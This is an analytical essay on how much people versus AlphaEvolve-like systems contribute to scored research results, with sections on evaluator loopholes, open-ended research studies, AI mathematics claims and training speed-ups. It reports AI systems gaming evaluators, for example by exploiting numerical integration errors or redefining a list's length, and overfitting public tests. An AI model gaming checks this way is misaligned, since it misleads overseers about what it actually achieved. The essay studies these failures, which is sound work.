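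With the assistant, an AI system may also write the evaluator's code while people decide what it should measure. One participant was looking for a small set of hyperplanes, flat cuts through a space of many dimensions, that would slice every edge of a figure. The search quickly reached an easy solution and then stalled because the score did not reflect partial progress. The participant asked whether partial scores were possible, so that 5.1 would mean a solution that used six hyperplanes but was close to needing only five. A member of the team suggested allowing incomplete solutions with a high penalty for each missed edge. In an audit, this decision about scoring counts as a human contribution even if an AI system wrote the code.

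The 2,300 experiments come to about 200 per participant. Participants seldom ran only one experiment on a problem; they typically started with short runs, corrected the set-up and only later let a run continue for days. An audit of only the final, successful run would therefore miss much of the human work. The study does not show how much work a typical result takes, because it counts months and experiments instead of hours, and because its participants had access to the developers and faced no strict limits on computing.

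### Loopholes and hints

AlphaEvolve often raised its score without solving the problem. The first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried was to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the overlap by numerical integration. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that the integration measured wrongly, which produced impossibly high scores. The team would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width, a restriction that worked on related problems. They had similar trouble when an evaluator tested a condition, such as a function being positive everywhere, only at selected points.

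A participant in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* found that AlphaEvolve had defined a new type of list and redefined its "length". Even with the AI tool that checked for loopholes, participants often found new loopholes during a run. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026), Bérczi guarded against one kind by requiring programs to give identical outputs for identical inputs.

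An impossible score is easy to notice, but one that is only slightly too good may not be. Auditors should therefore find out how people checked the final answer outside the search. A loophole in the evaluator matters little if an independent program or a proof later confirms the result, as in the work on MAX-4-CUT. It matters more for a result such as a scheduling rule, which people can only test on more workloads.

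Hints from people changed the results considerably, even when they contained no method. Georgiev and colleagues give an example from the geometry of finite fields, where a plane has $q^2$ points. A Nikodym set is a set of points such that every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to leave out as many points as possible. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that leave out on the order of $q \log q$ points. The team then added the hint that leaving out about $q^{3/2}$ was possible when $q$ is a perfect square. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that leave out a constant fraction of $q^{3/2}$ points, and eventually matched the known size. For $q = 10{,}201$, ignoring constant factors, $q^{3/2}$ is about eleven times as large as $q \log q$. On an open problem, people can't give this kind of hint with confidence, because they don't know how good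 the best answer is.

The team told AlphaEvolve about an existing optimisation method while working on a problem about how a function overlaps with its own mirror image. AlphaEvolve developed variants of it that lowered the best upper bound from 1.50992 to 1.5032. The team concluded that insightful advice almost always led to significantly better results. They also found that AlphaEvolve always performed much better when the user was an expert in the problem.

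AlphaEvolve sometimes did well with very little help. The team asked it to place electrons on a sphere so that their total energy was as low as possible, and gave it no advice on method. For fewer than 50 electrons, it matched the best known energies to within $10^{-8}$ in the first hour.

In another case, the team believed they knew the full range of constants for which an inequality about polynomials holds, and tried to confirm it with AlphaEvolve. Its results pointed to a slightly larger range. The team then realised that they had overlooked the consequences of requiring the polynomial's roots to add up to zero. They turned AlphaEvolve's numbers into two conjectured inequalities, which another mathematician later proved. AlphaEvolve helped to state the problem correctly, although people worked out what its numbers meant.

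### Which computer systems problems are suitable

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), at the University of California, Berkeley, study how to build better networks, databases and operating systems. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, they divide a project in their field into five stages: formulating the problem, building a way to evaluate solutions, devising a solution, evaluating it and writing the paper. The search automates devising and evaluating solutions, which took up a little over 40% of the time in a survey of 31 PhD students. Cheng and colleagues say the method makes the other stages neither easier nor harder.

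They consider a problem suitable if it meets three conditions:

- **The change is local.** A scheduler or a load balancer, which spreads work across machines, is a small piece of code that a model can rewrite on its own. The rules by which many machines agree on shared data are a poor fit, because many components depend on each other.
- **The evaluation is reliable.** It must show which of two solutions is better and whether both still do the same job. This is easy for a load balancer, where it is enough that every query reaches a copy of the right service. If a program may rewrite a database query in arbitrary ways, there is no general method for checking that it still returns the same answer.
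- **The evaluation is fast and cheap**, since a search may need thousands of them.

Cheng and colleagues also expect little benefit on problems that a standard optimisation program can solve directly. They are enthusiastic about the method and expect its range to grow, so they have little reason to understate what it can do.

People still make important choices even when a problem is suitable. One of the Berkeley case studies concerned a type of language model that divides its work among many sub-networks on different chips. OpenEvolve, the open-source version of AlphaEvolve, found an algorithm that redistributes these sub-networks five times as fast as the best existing one and balances the load equally well. OpenEvolve needs a single score, so the researchers combined balance and running time with equal weight. They admit they struggled to choose the weights, and different weights might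 have favoured a different algorithm.

Advice from people could also do harm. In a problem about ordering database transactions, a hint about grouping them led the search to worse designs. In another, about renting cheap cloud computers, the search did better when it started from a simple program than from a stronger one, which left it less room to explore.

The transaction problem also shows that people can supply an answer without meaning to. Starting from a random order, OpenEvolve arrived at the best published rule, but Cheng and colleagues think the paper describing it was probably in the language model's training data. They then relaxed the requirements to create a version with no previously known results, and OpenEvolve found an algorithm for it that cut the total running time by 34% compared with the published rule. The second result is better evidence that the system generated something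 new.

### Davis's objections a year later

Less than three weeks after DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, Davis objected to how little the company had disclosed, in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025). DeepMind had described the 13 mathematical problems on which AlphaEvolve set a record, but not the more than 37 others. It also had not said how much human time, how many attempts or how much computing the results took. Davis called the range of problems "remarkably narrow" and saw "zero evidence" that the system would be useful in science outside mathematics. But he thought the number of problems was clear progress over FunSearch, which DeepMind had at first applied to only four, and he found the savings in Google's own computing impressive.

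Georgiev and colleagues later answered much of the objection about disclosure. They describe all 67 problems they attempted, including some they tried only briefly. The failures include several searches for counterexamples to well-known conjectures. Davis had asked whether DeepMind tried the kissing problem only in 11 dimensions, and Georgiev and colleagues' table covers dimensions 1 to 11. They report that preparing a problem took people up to a few hours on average, but they don't break this down by problem or say how much time went into later hints and failed runs. This gap also matters for forecasts, because unpublished failures make a method look more reliable than it is.

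The longer list covers more areas of mathematics, but most of its problems still involve finding a better bound on some number, so the list is only a partial answer to the criticism of narrowness.

Davis's statement about science outside mathematics was reasonable in June 2025, but it is now out of date. In its report of May 2026, Google DeepMind describes these three uses:

- **Genomics.** AlphaEvolve improved DeepConsensus, an existing Google model that corrects errors in DNA sequencing. The number of errors in detecting genetic variants fell by 30%.
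- **Power grids.** The task is to decide how to run a grid cheaply without breaking its physical limits. AlphaEvolve raised the share of cases in which a neural network found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%.
- **Quantum computing.** AlphaEvolve suggested circuits for simulating molecules on Google's Willow processor, with a tenth of the error of circuits that people had optimised by conventional means.

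All three uses have an obvious numerical score: the number of errors, the share of workable solutions and the circuit's error. The report does not say who chose these scores, but users normally supply the evaluator, so people very probably set the score each time. In genomics and on power grids, people had also built the model that AlphaEvolve improved.

These uses show that scored problems outside mathematics can be valuable, but not that AlphaEvolve can do research without a score. A director at the sequencing company PacBio said the better data "might enable the discovery" of disease-causing mutations, so researchers would still have to make the discovery. The report also mentions neuroscience models that people can interpret. These could be a harder test, because interpretability has no obvious score, but the report gives no details. DeepMind chose which successes to include, and the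 report does not say how much human time they took or which attempts failed.

### How much supervision each problem needs

Georgiev and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve can handle large classes of problems "without requiring extensive expert supervision for each new problem". Preparing a problem took them up to a few hours on average, which supports this claim. So does the problem of electrons on a sphere, where they gave no advice on method. They think setting up each problem in the traditional way would typically take much longer, but they did not measure this.

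The claim is in tension with the team's conclusion that expert advice almost always improved the results. It also leaves out what the team had learned beforehand. They say they got better at prompting AlphaEvolve with practice, and their first problem went badly because they lacked this experience. The few hours are therefore the time one more problem takes people who already know the system well.

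The claim is most convincing for a new problem that resembles earlier ones, such as packing another shape, where people can reuse much of the evaluator and the goal is to match known results. It is weaker for new records, since several came only after a hint. It is little evidence about fields where nobody has yet worked out a good way to score solutions. In those fields, the many months that DeepMind's internal experts needed are probably a better estimate than a few hours.

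### Signs of a bad audit

An audit that attributes every step is suspicious, because published papers rarely contain enough information to do that. The auditor has probably filled the gaps with assumptions that favour their own view. A tally such as "AI did two steps out of seven" is also a bad sign, because the steps differ greatly in difficulty, and people and the system often share one. For the difference basis, the tally would credit AlphaEvolve with generating the candidates but omit that it failed until people gave it the right code.

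Sceptics can make the opposite mistake by dismissing every result because a person wrote the evaluator. An audit that uses this standard doesn't measure what people contributed, because the difference basis and the polynomial inequality would count as equally good evidence, even though people supplied a key idea for one and AlphaEvolve exposed their mistake in the other.

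## Judging whether success on scored problems carries over to open-ended research

An audit of a past result shows who did what, but not what else the AI system could have done. People may have chosen the questions and written the evaluators because language models cannot, or because nobody had tried leaving these tasks to the models. Anyone who cites AlphaEvolve as a sign that automated research is near is predicting that AI systems will soon do these tasks too.

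Whether success carries over depends largely on the kind of feedback a problem provides. All the successes of evolutionary program search come from problems with a graded score, which is the easiest setting because the score can rank failed attempts. A yes-or-no check, such as checking a proof in Lean, shows only whether an attempt is right. For many research questions, the only feedback comes from experts, who are slow and often disagree.

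### Why success might not carry over

The argument against carry-over makes these claims:

- Evolutionary program search improves only by comparing scores, so without an evaluator it has nothing to select on.
- Nobody knows how to write an evaluator that recognises a good question or a useful new concept.
- Improving code under a score takes different abilities from choosing questions and forming concepts.

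The claim about selection is true of the method by design. The claim about evaluators is mostly true, although people can sometimes build a rough substitute for one. The dispute is about abilities, because a language model could be good at both scored problems and open-ended research even if the search around it uses only its ability to solve scored problems.

A commenter on LessWrong argued in 2025 that AlphaEvolve's results have almost nothing to do with whether language models can innovate elsewhere. On this view, AlphaEvolve improved code that uses computing power to beat records, and people already knew language models could sometimes improve such code. The best reply, according to the commenter, is that AI research also takes place in this kind of setting, so a system like AlphaEvolve might improve itself. The commenter called this a Catch-22, because if language models can make discoveries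 only in such limited settings, no realistic amount of self-improvement would lead to runaway growth in general intelligence, or a "Singularity".

The Catch-22 holds only if the limit remains after the improvements, which isn't guaranteed. Developers train language models on a scored task, predicting text, yet the models have picked up abilities that nobody was scoring, such as translation. A training method found by scored search could likewise produce a model that is better at unscored work. But this needs separate evidence, and AlphaEvolve's kernels don't provide it, since they speed up the same training without changing what the model learns.

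*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the sceptics some support. It examined 121 runs of four open systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on 16 tasks. The most common edit was to adjust a numerical setting. Changes to a program's structure were rarer but more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the run. On programming-contest problems, the team also rescored programs on private tests that the search had not used. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems, so a better public score did not reliably mean a better program. Gains that may not carry over to new test cases of the same problem are poor evidence about open-ended research.

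In *The Little Scientist*, independent researcher Smith (2026) tested whether an AI agent does better when it has to follow the scientific method. The agent had to state a hypothesis, predict a number, write code, test it and explain any difference between the prediction and the result. It wrote an algorithm for finding recurring patterns in DNA that scored 0.842 on the main benchmark, against 0.803 for a standard tool. Smith then committed to an experimental design in advance and ran ten variants of the set-up. Seven did no better than drawing independent samples from the same model and keeping the best. The full scientific procedure did worse than this simple sampling and used seven to eight times as much text. Smith concludes that automated research is "sampling, selection, and remixing".

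If that is right, little of the method's success would carry over to problems without a score, because removing the score also removes the selection. But one person's experiments on scored problems are too narrow to support that conclusion. Drawing many samples works well when a program can pick out the best one, so these experiments can't show how much careful reasoning helps when no program can do that.

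### Why it might, and Clark's forecast

The opposing argument is that researchers can turn much of their work into scored problems, and that AI research in particular needs few radical ideas, so little open-ended work is left. This argument doesn't depend on language models becoming good at open-ended work in general.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made this case at length in *Automating AI Research* in May 2026. He gives a probability of 60% or more that AI research and development with no human involvement, meaning an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor, will happen by the end of 2028. He gives 30% for 2027 and does not expect it in 2026, though he thinks one model might train another from start to finish within a year or two, probably below the level of the best models. He calls his view reluctant and says it rests mainly on public information.

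Clark thinks AI research is more like building with Lego than discovering general relativity. Researchers take a system that works, give it more data or computing power, see what breaks, find an engineering fix and scale it up again. Much of the rest is running variations on earlier experiments, and AI can choose the variations. Ideas like the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come along only occasionally. Clark doesn't think AI can invent radical new ideas yet, but he thinks it can advance the field without them, though more slowly. He does expect AI research to need some creativity, so he thinks its automation is more likely to come after 2027. If it has not arrived by the end of 2028, he says, that will probably reveal a fundamental deficiency in the current approach that people will have to invent a way to fix.

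His evidence comes mainly from benchmarks other than AlphaEvolve's problems:

| Test | Task | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench | Fix real software faults | about 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% (2026) |
| METR's time horizon | Complete tasks of a given length half the time | 4 minutes (2023) | about 12 hours (2026) |
| CORE-Bench | Reproduce a paper's results from its code | about 21.5% (2024) | 95.5% (2025) |
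| MLE-Bench | Compete in 75 machine-learning contests | 16.9% (2024) | 64.4% (2026) |
| Anthropic's training task | Speed up the training code of a small model | 2.9-fold (May 2025) | 52-fold (April 2026) |

For comparison, Clark says a person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up on the training task.

Clark acknowledges that every benchmark has flaws and asks readers to look at the overall trend. Combining many tests helps when each is flawed in its own way, but these tests share a limitation, which is that somebody has already set the task and decided what counts as success. Clark makes this point himself about kernels, which he says are unusually suited to AI because they have "easily verifiable rewards", and it also applies to most of his other evidence.

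Clark gives less evidence about work without such rewards. In one example, mathematicians used a Gemini-based system on about 700 Erdős problems and got 13 solutions, one of which they thought mildly interesting. Clark calls such signs very preliminary and says mathematics and computer science may be exceptions.

The benchmarks therefore support Clark's claim that AI can automate a great deal of AI engineering. He says it is not yet clear how much of AI research it can automate. To get from engineering to a 60% chance of full automation, he relies on the Lego picture, which he supports with a description of how the field works rather than a measurement. The description is plausible, but someone who thinks the rare ideas account for most of the progress could accept every number in the table and still reject the forecast.

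### Tests with and without a score

PostTrainBench, another benchmark Clark cites, comes close to real AI development. An AI agent receives a small language model that has had only basic training and must improve the model's performance on a given test. According to AISA Group's *PostTrainBench*, the agent has ten hours on one graphics processor and can use the evaluation script. Clark reports top scores of 25% to 28% as of April 2026, compared with 51% for the versions the models' own developers trained.

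Scores have risen since then. LLM Stats' *PostTrainBench* lists MiniMax M3 at 37.1%, and AnotherWrapper's *Posttrain Bench* (2026) had Kimi K3 at 36.6% in August, so the higher score is nearly three-quarters of the human figure. Each site has a score for only one model, so other models may well do better. These scores are good evidence that AI is taking over more of the routine work, but not that its success carries over to open-ended research, because an agent that has the evaluation script is working on a scored problem.

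Two studies from the summer of 2026 are more informative when read together because both used the language model Claude Opus 4.8 as the researcher. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave it scored problems, while Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave it unscored ones.

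| | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Train a model out of a known kind of bad behaviour | Answer the central question of an unpublished paper |
| Number of tasks | 10 | 2 |
| Time for each | up to 48 hours | six days |
| Feedback during the work | Scores on three to five benchmarks | Comments and verdicts from AI reviewers |
| Final judge | A benchmark the agents never saw, and simulated conversations | Authors of the unpublished papers |
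| Outcome | Agents reduced all ten behaviours | Authors rejected both papers |

The bad behaviours in the work of Chen and colleagues are alignment failures, ways in which a model departs from what its developers intend, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistakes. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel and could see one another's results. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train a small model for about half an hour and receive a score. For each benchmark *b*, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

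$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{\text{optimum}_b - \text{baseline}_b}$$

A method that raises a model's score from 60 to 80 out of 100 closes half the gap to the maximum. The agents tried to increase the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap closed on each benchmark, which falls to zero if the model fails to improve on even one. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified.

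The best methods also worked on the unseen benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times as large, so improvements that agents find while optimising a score can carry over to related problems. But when agents worked on a single benchmark instead of several, their results did not generalise.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas. Each had up to eight hours but could not test and revise their ideas. On all seven failures for which people submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human ideas closed 20%. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, while each person had only one.

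More surprisingly, agents did no better when they started from a researcher's idea than when they chose their own direction. With AlphaEvolve, expert hints had almost always helped. Choosing a direction is part of open-ended research, so this is some evidence that success on scored problems carries over. But the agents were choosing how to raise a score that people had already defined, and they mostly stayed close to the literature. When the problem was the tendency to agree with users, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach.

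One early experiment resembles Clark's scenario. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The score covers only the ten failures, and Sonnet 5 was not allowed to propose new training methods.

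Chen and colleagues acknowledge that if a failure is new or too rare to have a benchmark, their agents "have nothing to hill-climb against". Their paper's title limits the claim to well-characterized failures, but the title of the version on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, does not.

Kirgis and colleagues tested an agent on open-ended research without benchmarks. They used two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model has changed in character. The agent received each paper's central question, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics processors. It could not look up the answers because they were not online, and the papers' authors knew the questions well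 enough to judge its work in detail.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults on rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The papers, however, scored 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' own early approaches. But when those ideas ran into difficulties, the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets, gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours and settled for a negative result. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. In about fifteen rounds of self-review, the AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. People had already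 chosen the question in both cases, so the agents failed at an easier task than full open-ended research.

The reviewer's verdict could be turned into a score, and Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable reviewer could drive quick progress. Their AI reviews raised many of the same faults as the human experts, but the researchers can't tell whether the AI reviewer was reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good. Another AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. A search that selected papers on that reviewer's verdict would probably have produced papers that the reviewer would accept, whether or not they were good. Human verdicts are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

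Two rejected papers are a small sample. The graders knew an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they could not report that they had nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The researchers repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and saw most of the same failures, although this agent found a realistic dataset. They could not test Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic deliberately limits that model's ability to do AI research.

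The two studies aren't a controlled comparison, since their tasks and surrounding software differed. But both used the same language model, so the gap is hard to attribute to the model. A likely reason for it is that an agent with a score can see when an idea is failing and can't improve its result by adding a caveat. Without a score, the agents had to judge their own progress, and they did this badly.

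### Mathematics without a graded score

FunSearch could not handle theorem proving because proof attempts had no useful score, but by 2026 general-purpose language models were producing proofs and counterexamples. Published accounts of the later work do not describe an outside evaluator that graded the attempts.

Claims that AI has solved open research problems need checking. In October 2025, OpenAI employees announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, but The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that it had only found existing papers. Proofs written in ordinary language lack even an automatic yes-or-no check. When OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research-level problems in February 2026, it noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert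 review.

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. It found arrangements in which the number of pairs grows as $n^{1+\delta}$ for a fixed positive δ, and a mathematician later showed that δ could be 0.014. Nine mathematicians signed a companion paper on the proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

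The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture has the firmest verification. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns polynomial maps, which use polynomials to send each point of a space to a point in the same space. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. The conjecture is that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced that this is false. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that he had worked on it with Claude Fable 5. In his announcement, he credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question.

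Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that others had verified the result by the next morning. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, then checked it independently with the proof checker Isabelle. The map works in three dimensions and its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points to the same point, so it has no inverse. Ramos and colleagues also extend the counterexample to every higher dimension. The two-dimensional case remains open.

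A routine calculation can check a proposed map for this problem, but it doesn't give a graded score, so learning that a candidate is wrong does little to indicate where to look next. One could invent a score, for instance by measuring how much the determinant varies. A general model that can run code might do this itself, but the published accounts don't show whether Claude did. If it did, it supplied a step that AlphaEvolve's users normally supply.

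In August 2026, OpenAI published results on a much larger scale in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which covers problems that it says had been open for a long time. Each solution cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model and grouped them into 372 families of related results. This time it disclosed how many problems the model had attempted, about 4,000. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most of the results came from one fixed procedure and took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The exceptions included a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture.

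The state of verification is mixed:

- OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 more, Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* adds.
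- About 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean as of late November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.
- The panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

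Even a proof in Lean can leave the accompanying paper unverified, because Lean checks only the code. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a Cambridge team later showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The team's leader still thinks the Lean code contains a solution.

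OpenAI's claim of 26 October about Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, is more doubtful and can't be cited as settled. OpenAI said that its model had proved that the theory exists in a rigorous mathematical sense, but outside experts could not at first see the 1,147-page manuscript. After its release, the blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock* rejected the claim that the manuscript solves half of the official prize problem.

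It is also unclear who posed the problems. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the 722 manuscripts answer questions so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubt anyone at OpenAI thought of them. They suspect the model did, Infobae reports, and OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked. OpenAI has not published the prompts. If the mathematicians are right, the manuscripts would be evidence about AI's ability to choose research questions, and FunSearch and AlphaEvolve offer almost no evidence about that.

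### Whether the earlier systems were a first sign

People who saw FunSearch and AlphaEvolve as a first sign that AI would make discoveries in mathematics were right. The Jacobian counterexample came 14 months after AlphaEvolve was announced. Anyone who believed in 2025 that language models could make discoveries only when given a graded score was wrong, at least about mathematics, and the Catch-22 is no longer persuasive there.

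But the new ability doesn't seem to have come from extending AlphaEvolve's loop to problems without a score, and nothing published about the 2026 results suggests that it did. Both approaches use a language model to propose ideas, and AlphaEvolve already did better with stronger models, so its records were a sign that the models' proposals were improving. Citing those records as evidence that evolutionary program search would grow into open-ended research gets the cause wrong, even if AI does go on to do such research.

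A score may still have played a part during training, since developers commonly train language models by rewarding correct answers to problems that a program can check. If the mathematical ability came from this training, it should spread quickly to other fields with checkable answers and more slowly to those where only experts can judge. The evidence so far fits this pattern, with hundreds of claimed theorems but two rejected machine-learning papers.

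A simpler possible explanation is that OpenAI's unreleased model is newer and stronger than Claude Opus 4.8. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with more papers and newer models, which would help distinguish between the two explanations. If models that can prove open conjectures still write papers that experts reject, the lack of a check is probably holding them back. If the experts start accepting the papers, the argument against carry-over will lose most of its support.

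Mathematicians have yet to use concepts from a model in further theory, which is what the LessWrong sceptic asked for. OpenAI says the work on unit distances has already inspired further developments, which is closer to that standard than a record for packing hexagons. But Hindustan Times describes many of the laboratories' recent papers as almost impenetrable to human readers, which would make it hard for mathematicians to extract concepts they could build on.

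## Calculating how much AlphaEvolve sped up AI development

AlphaEvolve could have sped up AI development without doing any open-ended research, because faster code saves computing time no matter who or what wrote it. Google has published enough numbers to estimate the speed-up roughly. In May 2025, Novikov and colleagues reported that an important kernel had become 23% faster and that this had cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The reduction in training time is small because the kernel does only a small part of the work.

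### From a faster kernel to a shorter training run

Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967, gives the gain for a whole job when one part of it speeds up. If the part takes a fraction *f* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes *S* times as fast, where

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

In the denominator, $1-f$ is the time for everything else, which does not change, and $f/s$ is the new time for the faster part. Suppose a kernel takes 10% of a training run. Doubling its speed shortens the run by 5%, which is half of what making it instantaneous would save. *AutoKernel* (2026) presents an AI agent that uses this formula to decide which kernels to work on. The agent moves on when it has doubled a kernel's speed, spent two hours on it, come within 10% of the chip's peak performance or undone five changes in a row.

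Google has not published *f* for its kernel, but the two reported numbers imply a value. If "23% faster" means that the kernel runs 1.23 times as fast, it needs 1/1.23 of its former time, a saving of 18.7%. Training time fell by 1%, so

$$f \times 0.187 = 0.01, \qquad f \approx 5.3\%$$

If Google meant that the kernel takes 23% less time, the kernel's share of training time is 4.3%. Rounding matters more than this ambiguity, since a reported 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, which puts the share between 2.7% and 8%. The calculation also assumes that every second saved in the kernel shortens the run by a second. Chips in a large training run sometimes wait for one another, and if some of the time saved in the kernel is spent waiting instead, the kernel's true share is larger.

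If the kernel accounts for 5.3% of training time, even reducing its runtime to zero would cut training time by only 5.3%. AlphaEvolve has already achieved nearly a fifth of that reduction. Any reduction beyond 5.3% would have to come from other parts of training.

### Converting the saving into days of progress

A 1% saving is easier to judge next to the progress that AI developers make anyway. Each year they find ways to train an equally capable model with less computing, and researchers call the rate of this improvement growth in algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, a saving of a fraction *x* is worth

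$$t = \frac{\ln\left(1/(1-x)\right)}{\ln g} \text{ years}$$

The formula uses logarithms because successive gains multiply. If growth is threefold per year, a 1% time saving equals about 3.3 days of growth (0.01005/1.0986 of a year). If growth is sixfold, it equals about 2 days. Matching a full year of threefold growth would take about 109 independent gains, each removing 1% of the remaining time. Even if the kernel ran instantly, the saving would equal only about 18 days of threefold growth.

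This one-time gain puts Google 3.3 days ahead of where it would have been, and Google stays 3.3 days ahead unless the gain helps produce further gains. If AlphaEvolve delivered one such saving every year, algorithmic progress would be about 1.009 times as fast. Google can use the saved computing either to train a slightly better model or to finish a training run slightly earlier.

The conversion depends on the growth rate, which is very uncertain. The threefold figure comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which studied 231 models and found that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a similar rate from the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many benchmarks on one scale, led to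 an estimate of about sixfold growth. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article from February 2026, reviews these estimates and gives the writer's own best guess of tenfold.

The newest estimate is lower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 27 October 2026) pooled four earlier measurements and obtained growth of about 2.5-fold a year. It gives half the weight to the price of running models, because it is mainly about how much work AI researchers could do on a fixed stock of chips, and the other half to three studies of training.

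| Estimate | Growth per year | Range | Value of a 1% saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, language models | about 3-fold | 1.5- to 64-fold, on updated data | 3.3 days |
| *The Price of Progress* | about 3-fold | 1.5- to 6.8-fold on one benchmark | 3.3 days |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | about 6-fold | 2- to 50-fold | 2.0 days |
| Epoch AI, best guess of February 2026 | about 10-fold | 2- to 50-fold | 1.6 days |
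| Tadepalli, October 2026 | about 2.5-fold | 1.5- to 7.5-fold | 4.0 days |

Some estimates are not in the table. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests that the computing needed to match an existing capability might fall 60-fold a year, and at that rate a 1% saving is worth less than a day of progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess of fourfold a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

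The ranges are wide because developers often don't disclose how much computing they used, which leaves few models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training computing. Taken literally, a fivefold improvement in a month is growth of $5^{12}$, or 244 million-fold, a year. The statistical models have problems too. Epoch AI's newsletter article reports a criticism of an earlier paper by the same writer, which assumed that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. This assumption could have made growth look up to nine times too fast, according to the criticism. Most estimates also leave out much of the progress in post-training, the later stage of training in which models learn to reason and follow instructions.

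### Which kind of progress to compare it with

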